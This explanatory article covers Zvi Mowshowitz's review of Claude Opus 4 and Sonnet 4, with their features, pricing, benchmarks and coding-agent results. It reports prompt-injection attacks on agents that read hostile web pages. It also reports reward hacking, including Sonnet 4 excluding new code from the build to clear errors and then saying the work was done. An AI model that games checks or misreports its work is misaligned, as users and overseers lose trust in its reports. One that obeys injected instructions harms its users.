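# Zvi Mowshowitz's assessment of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4: capabilities and practical use

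## What was released in May 2025, and what was Mowshowitz's verdict?

Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions, write prose and code, and operate other software. The AI company Anthropic released them on Thursday 22 May 2025 and has since replaced both several times. Opus was larger and more expensive than Sonnet, which was the model for everyday work. In the two weeks after the release, many people were deciding whether to switch to the new models, and the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz published one of the longer assessments.

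Mowshowitz, an American, writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*. He studied mathematics, played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally, worked at the trading firm Jane Street Capital and ran a medical research company before AI became his main subject. He publishes a long, numbered digest of AI news every week and reviews major models in separate posts. Much of his writing concerns the long-run dangers of AI, but he also covers what he calls "mundane utility", the everyday practical value people get from existing models. The weekly digest has a regular section for cases where models provide it and another for cases where they don't.

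### How he reviews a model

Mowshowitz published his weekly digest *AI #117: OpenAI Buys Device Maker IO* (2025) on the day of the release, before he had anything to review. In it he noted that Anthropic had a livestream coming up at 12:30. He covered the models in *Claude 4 You: Safety and Alignment* (2025) on 25 May and *Claude 4 You: The Quest for Mundane Utility* (2025) on 26 May, then returned to them in two more digests, *AI #118* (2025) on 29 May and *AI #119* (2025) in early June.

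Mowshowitz deliberately waited four days before giving his verdict, though that is still a short time to get to know a model. He took a similar approach when the Chinese company DeepSeek updated its R1 model on 28 May, saying that he had learned little from the muted initial response and would hold his coverage until the following week "to give people time". He waits for others to use a model before he commits himself because he works mostly from their experience.

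The utility post combines benchmark results, user reactions and Mowshowitz's own experience with the models. He says benchmarks are "not a great measure, but they are indicative". He quotes several dozen users, many of them pseudonymous, and comments on some of the quotes. He arranges the general reactions roughly from disappointed to delighted.

The quotations are unrepresentative. People who post about a model within four days of its release are enthusiasts, and a large share of them are programmers. Mowshowitz knows this. A year later, in *Claude Opus 4.8: Capabilities and Reactions* (2026), he wrote that reading reactions takes "volume and calibration", since people "draw global conclusions from local data". Some users will call any new model terrible and others will call it wonderful, so a reviewer has to know the usual level of complaint and praise to recognize an unusual reaction.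 That is a sensible procedure, but readers can't check it, because they see only the quotations he picked and have to trust his judgment about the rest.

Mowshowitz also hadn't used the models for coding himself, though Anthropic was selling them mainly to programmers. In the safety post he said that the new coding tools appealed to him "once I'm sufficiently not busy to try coding again", and in *AI #119* he still hadn't started. On coding, he was reporting what programmers told him.

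Mowshowitz left safety almost entirely out of his post on the models' utility. He covered it at length in a separate post on Anthropic's 123-page system card (a developer's report on a model's testing), which is nearly all about safety. Safety still matters to ordinary users in a few places. Anthropic released Opus 4, though not Sonnet 4, under what it calls AI Safety Level 3, which combines tighter security around the model itself with filters meant to stop people from using it to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Mowshowitz guessed that the filters would add about 1% to computing costs and would very rarely block innocent requests outside certain areas of biology, chemistry and nuclear physics. Anyone who found them too annoying could switch to Sonnet 4. By early June he was a little more concerned, and wrote in *AI #119* that Anthropic needed a better way to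 handle stray passages in PDFs that set off the filters.

### What Anthropic released

Both models could answer almost at once or use extended thinking, a setting in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A new feature, still in beta, let the models use tools during that reasoning. Previously a model reasoned and then acted, but now it could reason, run a web search, reason about the results and search again. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude 4* (2025), the models could also run several tools at the same time and, when a developer gave them access to files, keep notes for themselves. Opus, for instance, wrote itself a navigation guide while playing Pokémon. These notes were separate from memory of a user across chats, which Claude did not yet have.

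Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, became generally available on the same day after a period as a research preview. A programmer types a request in a terminal, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands. Extensions for two widely used families of code editor, VS Code and JetBrains, now showed its proposed edits inside the file, so that the programmer could review them in the usual place. A beta integration with GitHub, the site where many teams store and review code, let people tag Claude on a proposed change and have it respond to a reviewer's comments or fix a failing test. And a software development kit gave other developers the core of the agent to build their own on. (Mowshowitz's summary has a small slip here: he gives the command that installs the GitHub integration as though it went with the development kit.)

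Four more features were for developers who use Claude through its application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to Claude.

- **Code execution.** Claude could write Python, a common programming language, and also run it in a sealed-off environment. A request to analyze a spreadsheet could therefore come back with computed figures and a chart, where before the developer got code and had to run it.
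- **The MCP connector.** MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a shared standard for linking models to outside tools and data. Developers used to write their own code to manage each connection. With the connector they supplied a server's address and Claude did the rest. Mowshowitz explains the appeal of the protocol briefly: one command lists the tools a server offers, another calls one of them, and that is all there is to it.
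- **The Files API.** A developer could upload a document once and refer to it in later conversations, which saves sending the same manual with every question.
- **One-hour prompt caching.** Anthropic's servers could already hold on to a processed prompt for five minutes so that the next request didn't have to start from scratch. The new option kept it for an hour. Anthropic put the savings from caching long prompts at up to 90% of the cost and 85% of the delay.

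Constellation Research, in *Anthropic advances with Claude 4, APIs, MCP highlight a move upstack*, described an agent that combines the features. It looks up tasks in the project-management program Asana through the connector, takes in the relevant reports through the Files API and analyzes them. The firm, which writes for business readers, considered the API features the day's most interesting news for companies. Mowshowitz covered them briefly, mostly in Anthropic's words, and added that the connector works only with servers that support the protocol and that its reliability was still to be seen.

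In the safety post, he raised a more serious reservation about agents that read outside material. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or document to try to make the model obey them, which is known as prompt injection. In Anthropic's tests, such attacks still succeeded at least 11% of the time. Mowshowitz called that "whitelist territory", meaning that users should point the agent only at sources they already trust.

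The new models cost the same as the previous Opus and Sonnet. Anthropic charges by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, and charges more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads.

| Model | Per million tokens read | Per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | $15 | $75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $3 | $15 |

Suppose someone sends a report of 15,000 words, or about 20,000 tokens, and gets back a 2,000-token summary. With Opus, the input costs 30 cents and the output 15, for a total of 45 cents. With Sonnet, the same job costs 9 cents. These sums are small, but a coding agent can easily make a hundred such calls in an afternoon, which would cost $45 with Opus or $9 with Sonnet. Caching narrows the dollar gap. At the full 90% saving, having Opus reread the report for a second question would cost 3 cents instead of 30.

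### The verdict

Mowshowitz opened the utility post with a catchphrase, "They're good models, sir". He wrote that Opus 4 was "probably the best model available today" for someone who doesn't care about price or speed, and that Sonnet 4 was "probably best in its class for many purposes" for someone who cares somewhat. He limited these judgments to the time of posting because things escalate quickly.

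The condition about price matters more to some users than to others. A developer who pays by the token pays five times as much for Opus 4 as for Sonnet 4. Most individuals don't pay that way, because Anthropic included both models in its paid subscriptions and offered Sonnet 4 free. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #119* that for human use, as opposed to automated tools, cost is "essentially irrelevant" once a person has chosen a subscription. He said "Use Opus for everything" was definitely not correct as a rule, but not a bad rule for an average paying customer who wasn't hitting the usage limits. So within two weeks, the condition more or less no longer applied to that customer. Anthropic later cut the price for developers too. The software developer Simon Willison lists Opus 4.5 through 4.8 at $5 and $25 per million tokens, a third of what Opus 4 cost.

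Mowshowitz based "best available" on a narrow comparison, a "three horse race" between Anthropic, OpenAI (whose strongest reasoning model was o3) and Google (which had Gemini 2.5 Pro). He left out Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, "until proven otherwise", and thought a true fourth contender was more likely to be DeepSeek. He doesn't argue for this at any length. On release day he had written in *AI #117* that he found it harder and harder to believe anyone used Grok, but that was only an impression. The utility post includes one piece of supporting evidence, a coding leaderboard on which every entry above DeepSeek's R1 involved a model from one of the three leading companies. R1 ranked slightly above Sonnet 4 without extended thinking, which gives some support to his choice of DeepSeek as the likeliest fourth.

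Mowshowitz was less enthusiastic about Sonnet 4 than Anthropic, which had advertised it as a significant upgrade to Sonnet 3.7, released earlier that year. He thought Sonnet 4 deserved its new version number for its "agentic aspects", meaning work in which a model uses tools over many steps, but that it "isn't a big leap over 3.7 for other purposes". So someone who wanted a model to fix a program had a good reason to upgrade, but someone who wanted help with a letter had much less of one.

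He then disclosed that more than 90% of his own use had been of Opus, so he couldn't speak to the comparison directly. His judgment of Sonnet therefore rests on benchmarks and on the people he quotes, several of whom don't say which of the two new models they had tried. One wrote that the release felt like a 3.8, another that it was more of a 3.9, and a third meant it as very high praise when he called it what 3.7 should have been. These remarks fit the view that Claude 4 was an increment on 3.7 for a good many users, but they are weak evidence about Sonnet in particular. The verdict on Opus deserves more confidence because Mowshowitz had been using it for days.

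He also reported signs of "small model smell" in Sonnet 4. A smaller model has fewer adjustable values in which to store what it learns, so developers who focus on making it good at common requests may have to give up some ability on rare ones, such as those involving obscure facts, odd puzzles or an unusual tone of voice. "That's what Opus is for," Mowshowitz wrote. He gave a similar explanation for personality when a user found Sonnet technically creative but tool-like, without the character of the older Sonnet 3.5. Smaller models face more of these tradeoffs, he answered, whereas Opus could to a larger extent "be all things at once".

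The clearest report that Sonnet 4 seemed like a small model came from a user named Hasan Can, who said that outside coding it felt smaller than its predecessor. He suggested that either Anthropic had made the model smaller or new training had overwritten old abilities, a known problem called catastrophic forgetting. Users can't tell which from the outside, and Anthropic did not publish either model's size, so his remark is best read as a description of how Sonnet behaved. It fits one odd result in Anthropic's announcement, where Sonnet 4 matched the much more expensive Opus 4 on the main coding benchmark. Anthropic may have tuned the cheaper model for common programming work, or the benchmark may have been too coarse to separate the two.

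## What did the benchmarks show, and how much weight did he give them?

Mowshowitz thinks poorly of benchmarks but reads them anyway, because he believes a reader can learn a lot by looking at the details and combining the scores with other information. He mainly concluded from Claude 4's headline results that the field needed better tests. Another commentator, xjdr, had advised people to stop looking at scores because current benchmarks were terrible. Mowshowitz partly sympathized and agreed that people learn little from a rising number alone. He still wanted the scores for his overall picture of a model, and he noticed that there were remarkably few for Claude 4 compared with other recent releases.

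### Anthropic's own scores

Anthropic led with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. OpenAI put the set together in 2024 and describes the method in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Each problem is a fault that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and a programmer later fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. That fix then has to pass hidden tests, some of which check that the fault is gone and others that nothing else has broken.

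Anthropic ran the benchmark without extended thinking and gave the models just two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Opus 4 scored 72.5% and Sonnet 4 scored 72.7%, a difference of about one problem in 500. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) lists o3 at 69.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 63.2%. The comparison with o3 is slightly uneven because OpenAI tested its models on only 477 of the problems.

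Anthropic also published higher scores that used parallel test-time compute, meaning the model made several attempts at each problem. Anthropic discarded any attempt that broke the tests visible in the project, then had an internal scoring model choose the best of the rest. This raised Opus's score by 6.9 points and Sonnet's by 7.5.

The other headline benchmark, Terminal-bench, measures how well a model carries out tasks in a computer's terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. *Claude 4 Advances Code Generation*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says Anthropic got its 43.2% for Opus by running the model inside Claude Code. With the benchmark's own agent software, Opus scored 39.2%. The closest competitor, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, scored 30.3% with the same software, so the like-for-like lead was about 9 points, not 13.

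| Test and setup | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, single attempt | 72.5% | 72.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, best of several attempts | 79.4% | 80.2% |
| Terminal-bench, with Claude Code | 43.2% | 35.5% |
| Terminal-bench, with the benchmark's own agent | 39.2% | 33.5% |

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, called the benchmarks "meh" in *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* (2025). He objected to Anthropic showing the boosted scores as shaded extensions on the bars of its charts, because customers had no access to the internal scoring model and couldn't get those results themselves. He thought the bars looked much less impressive without the shading. He would have accepted the higher scores if Anthropic had sold the method as a product, as OpenAI did with o1-pro.

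He also thought Anthropic had chosen its tests very narrowly. Of the seven it reported, he classed three as mostly agentic coding, three as knowledge and one as very hard math. Google's list for Gemini 2.5 Pro was longer and more varied, and SWE-bench Verified was the only test on it that came close to measuring agentic work.

The complaint about selection is the stronger of the two. Claude led on SWE-bench Verified without the boost, and Google's own 63.2% already came from several attempts that Gemini itself then judged. But buyers could learn little from Anthropic's list about uses other than programming. Lambert considered the models better in general use than their scores suggested, and thought a less prominent test in the system card summed up the release best. It measured reward hacking (meeting the letter of a test without doing the task), and Claude 4 did far better on it than Sonnet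 3.7.

SWE-bench Verified has since lost most of its standing. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently. Its reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. A model that solved every problem in the set except those 82 would score about 84%, and Sonnet 4's boosted score was already close to that, at 80.2%.

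OpenAI also found that three later models, one of them Claude Opus 4.5, could recite parts of the original fixes from memory. It didn't report testing Opus 4 or Sonnet 4, so the audit doesn't show how much memorization helped them. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* pointed to a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* it estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. By then developers had other options, and *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* names DeepSWE, ProgramBench and ITBench-AA as strong contenders to replace the SWE-bench family.

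### The outside tests

Because there were so few official scores, Mowshowitz turned to tests that other people had run. Claude's best result came from LoCoDiff, in which a model reads the full history of edits to a file and must write out its current version. A single missed edit makes the answer wrong. Scott Swingle reported that Sonnet 4 got 33 of 50 right among the longest prompts, which ran from 60,000 to 98,000 tokens. No other model did that well even on the shortest prompts, of 2,000 to 21,000 tokens. Mowshowitz called it "a remarkably large leap". Fifty prompts is a small sample, and the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower, but luck probably doesn't explain a lead over models given much shorter prompts.

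Both Claude models underperformed on the Visual Physics Comprehension Test. Epoch AI's *VPCT*, a page by a research group that collects benchmark results, describes 100 pictures in which a ball is about to roll down some ramps and drop into one of three buckets. The model has to say which bucket. Three human volunteers got every picture right. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised by the Claude results, since earlier Claude models had also been weak on images. He presumed that Anthropic didn't prioritize this.

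He had more trouble with Aider polyglot, because Claude did worse on this coding test than its reputation among programmers would suggest. Aider is a programming assistant, and its benchmark has 225 difficult exercises in six programming languages. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* explains that the model edits the files it receives, and if its code fails the tests, it sees the results and gets one more try. When Mowshowitz wrote, o3 paired with GPT-4.1 led at 82.7%, followed by o3 alone, two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Opus in fifth place.

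The order was less firm than it looked. In a later copy of the leaderboard on Steel.dev, Opus has 72.0% and the March version of Gemini has 72.9%, a gap of two exercises. The leading pair has dropped to 78.2%, below o3 on its highest setting. Sonnet 4's result is harder to dismiss, because it scored below Sonnet 3.7. Willison reported in *Aider Polyglot leaderboard results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet* that the older model had taken first place in February 2025 with 64.9%.

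Mowshowitz wrote that these results did not seem to match users' experience. A key piece of evidence was Gemini's May update, which raised its Aider score by 3.7 points but by all accounts, he wrote, made it "actively worse" for anything but coding. He doesn't spell out the rest of the argument, but it seems to be that Aider measures a particular set of tasks, since a model can improve on it while getting worse at most other things, and that a low ranking is therefore weak evidence about a model's general usefulness.

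Google's model card supports much of this. It compares the March and May versions on eleven tests. The May version did better on two, Aider and another coding test, and slightly worse on the other nine. Some examples:

| Test | March version | May version |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 70.4% | 75.6% |
| Aider polyglot (edits written as changes to a file) | 68.6% | 72.7% |
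| SWE-bench Verified | 63.8% | 63.2% |
| AIME 2025 (competition math) | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 52.9% | 50.8% |
| Vibe-Eval (questions about images) | 69.4% | 65.6% |

The losses are all below four points, and Google described the two versions as similar outside coding, so "actively worse" somewhat overstates the difference. But *Overview of Google I/O benchmarking results* (2025), from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, also notes that the May version regressed in some evaluations and that Google's June version fixed this.

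The SWE-bench row is the most useful one for judging Aider. Gemini improved at self-contained exercises but not at repairing real projects, so a model's score can rise on one kind of programming test without rising on the other. Many of the programmers who liked Claude 4 also used it as an agent that tested and corrected its own work over many steps, and Aider leaves little room for that because it stops after the second attempt.

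In a later post, *Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0506 to 0605*, Mowshowitz noted that Opus 4 was ahead of the May Gemini on LiveBench, which covers a broader set of questions than Aider, where Gemini led. He also thought Google was tuning its models toward benchmarks and similar things, with noticeable and unpleasant effects, though he was confident it wasn't cheating. If he is right, a gain in Gemini's scores deserves a little less credit than the same gain from a company that doesn't do this.

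### A subtraction error and some trick questions

Mowshowitz also collected informal tests. The best known is the subtraction 8.8 − 8.11, which equals 0.69. Opus 4 answered −0.31. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, found it "pretty wild" that the model could do doctoral-level math problems and still get this wrong.

Mowshowitz was pretty sure of the cause, though not certain. In software, version 8.11 comes after version 8.8, and models are trained on many version numbers. He suggested that Opus is therefore strongly biased towards treating 8.11 as larger, which means the result has to be negative. A separate process works out the digits after the decimal point and gets 0.69. The model subtracts 1 to reconcile the two, then makes up an explanation that resembles how a person would do the sum. He added that models from different companies make the same mistake.

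Schoolbook subtraction can produce the same wrong answer by a slightly different route. Suppose the model treats 8.11 as the larger number, so it calculates 8.11 − 8.80 and then adds a minus sign. In the hundredths column, 1 − 0 is 1. In the tenths column it has to borrow, and 11 − 8 is 3. If it doesn't take the borrowed 1 from the units, they come to 8 − 8, or 0. The result is 0.31, which becomes −0.31 with the minus sign. So the answer is consistent with a mistake about which number is larger, but it doesn't show how the model did the rest of the calculation.

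Researchers have looked for the causes of such errors inside other models, though not inside Opus 4. Their work gives some support to the idea that a model handles a number's size and its digits separately. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that models represent each digit separately, as a position on a circle, and don't store the value of the whole number. This would explain why a model can get most of a calculation right and still be far off in value. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025) found that open models often leave out the minus sign when an answer is negative, even though the relevant information seems to be present inside the model. Opus made the reverse mistake and added a minus sign, but both errors suggest that models handle the sign separately from the digits.

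There is less evidence for the part about version numbers. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the related error of judging 9.11 larger than 9.9 to the way models split up text. The splitting often leaves "11" as one piece and "9" as another, and 11 is larger than 9. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) investigated the hypothesis that a similar mistake in a small Llama model from Meta depends on how the user formats the question. The paper lists an internal feature labeled "length confusion", which suggests that the extra digit itself may mislead the model. Neither explanation rules out the influence of version numbers, which also treat the 11 as a whole number, but Mowshowitz's account of where the expectation comes from is still a guess.

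He saw the same weakness in altered trick questions. A user named Max had shown that Opus 4 was easy to fool with a famous riddle that had a detail changed. (A common example is the old riddle in which the surgeon is the boy's mother, rewritten to say plainly that the surgeon is his father. Models have often still answered "his mother".) Mowshowitz thought Max had deliberately triggered a very strong expectation, which overrode the details in the question. Another user, Steve Strickland, asked for dog breeds ending in "i" with extended thinking turned off. The fourth breed Claude listed didn't end in "i", and Claude pointed this out itself.

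When someone asked about the point of these silly challenges, Max answered that they test common sense and gullibility, and asked whether anyone would let a model that makes such mistakes decide how to spend money. Mowshowitz replied, "Yeah, actually it's fine". He argued that any mind worth employing relies too heavily on its expectations in some narrow areas. The danger he saw was that an adversary could find and exploit those areas. He was also glad that none of the major labs was deliberately fixing the well-known examples, though he thought doing so would not be difficult.

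His answer works better for the riddles than for the subtraction. Few people will give an assistant a doctored riddle at work, but decimals of unequal length turn up in ordinary spreadsheets. A user who knew to ask the model to run code for its arithmetic would avoid the problem.

Claude did better on another informal test. Håvard Ihle asked four models to draw a map of Europe as an SVG, a format that describes a picture as a text list of shapes and coordinates. Other models had been struggling with this, and he thought Claude "really nails" it, though he saw much room for improvement. This doesn't conflict with Claude's poor scores on images, because a model can write SVG code without looking at a picture.

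### Did it deserve the number 4?

The results were uneven enough that some users thought Anthropic had chosen the wrong version number. Dominic de Bettencourt, who had called the model a 3.8, suspected that Anthropic had trained it to be very good at the company's own coding tasks without making it much smarter overall. Joao Eira, who had called it a 3.9, said it used tools better and had more recent knowledge, but saw no jump in ability that justified a new number. A user called Reply All Guy called it a "good model, not a great model" that still had all the classic weaknesses, and wondered why Anthropic was so optimistic about reaching human-level AI by 2027.

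Mowshowitz's verdict on Sonnet 4 was close to de Bettencourt's and Eira's. He differed mainly in thinking that a gain in agentic work was enough to justify a new version number. Lambert wrote that version numbers in AI were meaningless, given that OpenAI's best model was called o3 and Google had made a major advance in an intermediate update. He was happy for Anthropic to use a seemingly minor update to tidy up its naming scheme.

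## How well did the models work as coding agents?

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop with ordinary software. Claude Code sends the model the programmer's request and a list of tools, such as those for reading files, editing them or running commands. The model picks a tool, and the software carries out the action, adds the result to the session record and sends the whole record back to the model, which picks its next step. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting another action. To fix a failing test, for example, a model might run the test, read the error, open the file where it arose, change a line and run the test again.

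The model can recover from a bad first attempt because it receives the results of its actions, but it can also compound its mistakes while nobody is watching. Mowshowitz wasn't coding at the time, so he had only other people's reports of how often each happened with Claude 4.

### What programmers reported

Several of the happiest programmers had tried the new models on work that Sonnet 3.7 had failed at. Wild Paul, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that Claude 4 was "BREEZING through" jobs where 3.7 had been getting stuck in loops. In one evening it finished several tricky tickets (items on a programming team's to-do list) on the first attempt, though Paul had expected them to take days. For a user called Red 3, Opus 4 eventually wrote browser-automation code that 3.7 couldn't figure out. Alexander Doria got a fast version of Smith-Waterman, an algorithm for lining up two sequences, in a single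 try. Doria went back to o3 when the credits ran out and said it was not going well.

After finding a bug during a call with a client and writing a code change for it, a programmer called Nondescript Transfer asked both Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro to work out from the change how the bug had behaved and write the bug report. Claude got it right and wrote a better report than the team's testers usually did, while Gemini guessed the wrong bug. Before the update, Gemini had almost always beaten Sonnet 3.7 for this user. But Claude was running in Claude Code and Gemini in Aider, which may matter. Another programmer, Alex Mizrahi, thought Claude Code was the best environment of its kind, perhaps because Anthropic had developed it together with the models.

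The boldest claim came from Air Katakana, who wrote that Opus 4 "can literally replace junior engineers" and do their work faster, more cheaply and more accurately. Air Katakana said a programmer could type one prompt, make coffee and come back to find the work done, and complained that no one was talking about this. Mowshowitz replied, "I disagree. People are talking about it." He was joking about the complaint and did not address the claim itself. There is little in the claim to examine, because Air Katakana doesn't describe any particular task.

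The disappointed users were more specific. David asked the model to help move a chat program from an older OpenAI programming interface to a newer one. It wrecked everything, then "solved" the problem by rewriting the program for the old interface. David added that all models were having trouble with this migration. Sonnet 4 answered Haus Cole's first question with four supposed issues, none of which was right. Investigating false alarms like these can take a programmer more time than the model saves.

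The most useful report is from a tester, Gallabytes, who found Claude 4 still worse than Gemini at writing correct code on the first try. But Claude's code was a lot cleaner and easier to test, and it tested extensively and worked through the bugs without being prompted. Asked whether Claude was better overall, Gallabytes said it depended on the job. This would explain much of the disagreement. First-try accuracy matters more to someone who copies code out of a chat window than to someone who leaves an agent running, because the agent has time to find its own mistakes.

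### What one evening cost

A user called Moon tried Claude Code for the first time, forgot to eat dinner and was still going after midnight. Moon shared the session's log, which is the only itemized bill in Mowshowitz's post. The session lasted 4 hours and 34 minutes, added 3,436 lines of code, removed 594 and cost $12.36, or about $2.70 an hour. Calls to the models took 1 hour and 45 minutes, so the cost was about $7 per hour of model time.

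Opus doesn't appear in the log. It lists Haiku 3.5, a small and cheap model, and a Sonnet model with no version number. Multiplying the token counts by Anthropic's prices at the time reproduces the bill to the cent:

| Item | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, text stored in the cache | 1.6 million | $3.75 | $6.00 |
| Sonnet, text reread from the cache | 13.2 million | $0.30 | $3.96 |
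| Sonnet, text written | 105,100 | $15.00 | $1.58 |
| Sonnet, other text read | 3,900 | $3.00 | $0.01 |
| Haiku, text read | 888,300 | $0.80 | $0.71 |
| Haiku, text written | 24,800 | $4.00 | $0.10 |

Claude Code sent the growing record of the session back to Sonnet at every step, so Sonnet read more than a hundred times as much as it wrote. Without the cache discount, the 13.2 million reread tokens alone would have cost $39.60. The same session with Opus would have cost about $59, or nearly $13 an hour.

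Mowshowitz called Moon's bill "definitely Our Price Cheap" and told readers to look at absolute prices, not relative ones. He has a point, since even $13 an hour is small next to a programmer's pay. But the 3,436 lines of code don't show whether Moon got good value, because a long program can do the same job as a short one and Moon didn't say what the code was for.

### How long could Opus work on its own?

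Anthropic had said that Opus 4 could "work continuously for several hours". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, couldn't tell whether this meant that the model ran for hours, did work that takes people hours, or produced as much text as a person would in hours. These readings can give very different durations. In Moon's session, the model calls took less than two hours, but Sonnet wrote roughly 79,000 words, estimated from its token count at the usual ratio. A person typing 40 words a minute would need about 33 hours to write that much.

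Justin Halford replied that the quotation he had seen unambiguously said Opus had coded for seven hours. Mowshowitz thought the model should be judged by what it accomplishes rather than how long it runs, because "You don't want to give the model credit for working slowly."

Researchers can measure Brundage's second reading. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed that Opus 4 would have a time horizon of about 2.5 hours on the tests run by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do by themselves, because Opus seemed to him somewhat better than o3.

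METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organization arrives at such a number. It first pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a task takes a human, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The curve has this form, where *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer:

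chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is one half for any value of *b*. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't measure how long the agent itself runs. METR notes that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

METR's first time horizon estimates, in mid-2025, were about 80 minutes for Opus 4 and 65 for Sonnet 4. tdko pointed out in *tdko's Shortform* that this put Opus 4 slightly behind o3, which was at around 90. In January 2026, METR (2026) published an updated version, Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer. By then the figures under the old method had shifted a little. The table gives the estimates in minutes, with METR's confidence intervals in brackets.

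| Model | Old method | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44 to 144) | 101 (58 to 170) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75 (38 to 132) | not re-estimated |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) |

Greenblatt's figure of 150 minutes was higher than both estimates, though it falls within the revised interval. The estimates also don't support his premise that Opus was better than o3, but the gap between those two models is too small to mean much. METR (2026) put the method's error at about a factor of two in each direction and said it makes little sense to care whether one model is 10% or 20% ahead of another. The rise from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 is larger and agrees with what users like Wild Paul reported.

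The same data give a rough idea of how Opus would have done on tasks that take a human seven hours. Its time horizon was 101 minutes at 50% reliability and only 17 minutes at 80%. A curve through those two points (with *b* about 0.78) predicts success on about one seven-hour task in four. A single successful run of that length is therefore quite possible, but users should not have relied on getting one. By May 2026, METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, about the most that METR's tasks could measure.

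These tasks are also better defined than most paid work. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can score, and the people who set the human times had no prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) found that when METR ran an agent on a few real tasks from working projects, the agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed manual review. That is a good reason to doubt the line about junior engineers, whose code has to pass review.

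### Did the models still cheat?

A model can also get code to pass its tests by rigging them. Sonnet 3.7 was notorious for this kind of reward hacking. Anthropic's announcement said both new models were 65% less likely to use shortcuts or loopholes on agentic tasks that invite them, which is a big improvement but still leaves about a third of the problem.

Mizrahi first reported that Sonnet 4 appeared to have none of the cheating tendencies of Sonnet 3.7, but later said that Anthropic hadn't fixed the problem after all. Sonnet 4 had run into errors in TypeScript, a programming language whose compiler checks code for certain mistakes before it runs. It "temporarily" excluded the new code from the build, the step that assembles the finished program. This removed the errors but also the new feature, and Sonnet 4 still reported that everything was done properly.

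Mowshowitz quotes the two messages separately and doesn't comment on the change of mind, which affects how much to trust the other early reviews. This sort of cheating is easy to miss because the agent reports success, so a few days without noticing any is only modest evidence that there was none. METR searches its agents' runs for reward hacks using language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious runs before it settles the scores. An individual programmer can at least read the list of changed files, where an edit to the build settings or the tests would stand out.

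### Can programmers tell whether AI is helping?

A randomized trial by METR gives a more general reason for caution about such reports. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then allowed or forbade AI on each task at random, with equal odds. When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

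The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Outside experts had also predicted time savings, with economists estimating 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The trial doesn't show that Claude 4 slowed anyone down. It ran from February to June 2025 and mostly involved earlier models. The developers also knew their large, demanding codebases unusually well, and Becker and colleagues say the result doesn't mean AI is useless in other settings. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that a slowdown was plausible for the earlier models but much harder to believe for the generation of Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which needed far less guidance. The same developer had kept some important or daunting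 tasks out of the study for fear of having to do them without AI.

The trial does cast doubt on people's estimates of how much time they have saved. Wild Paul's estimate that the tickets would have taken days is the kind of judgment that the developers in the trial got wrong. Reports that compare two models on one job are more reliable because they don't require guessing how long the work would have taken without AI. Nondescript Transfer could see which bug report was correct, and Red 3 could see that one script worked and the other didn't.

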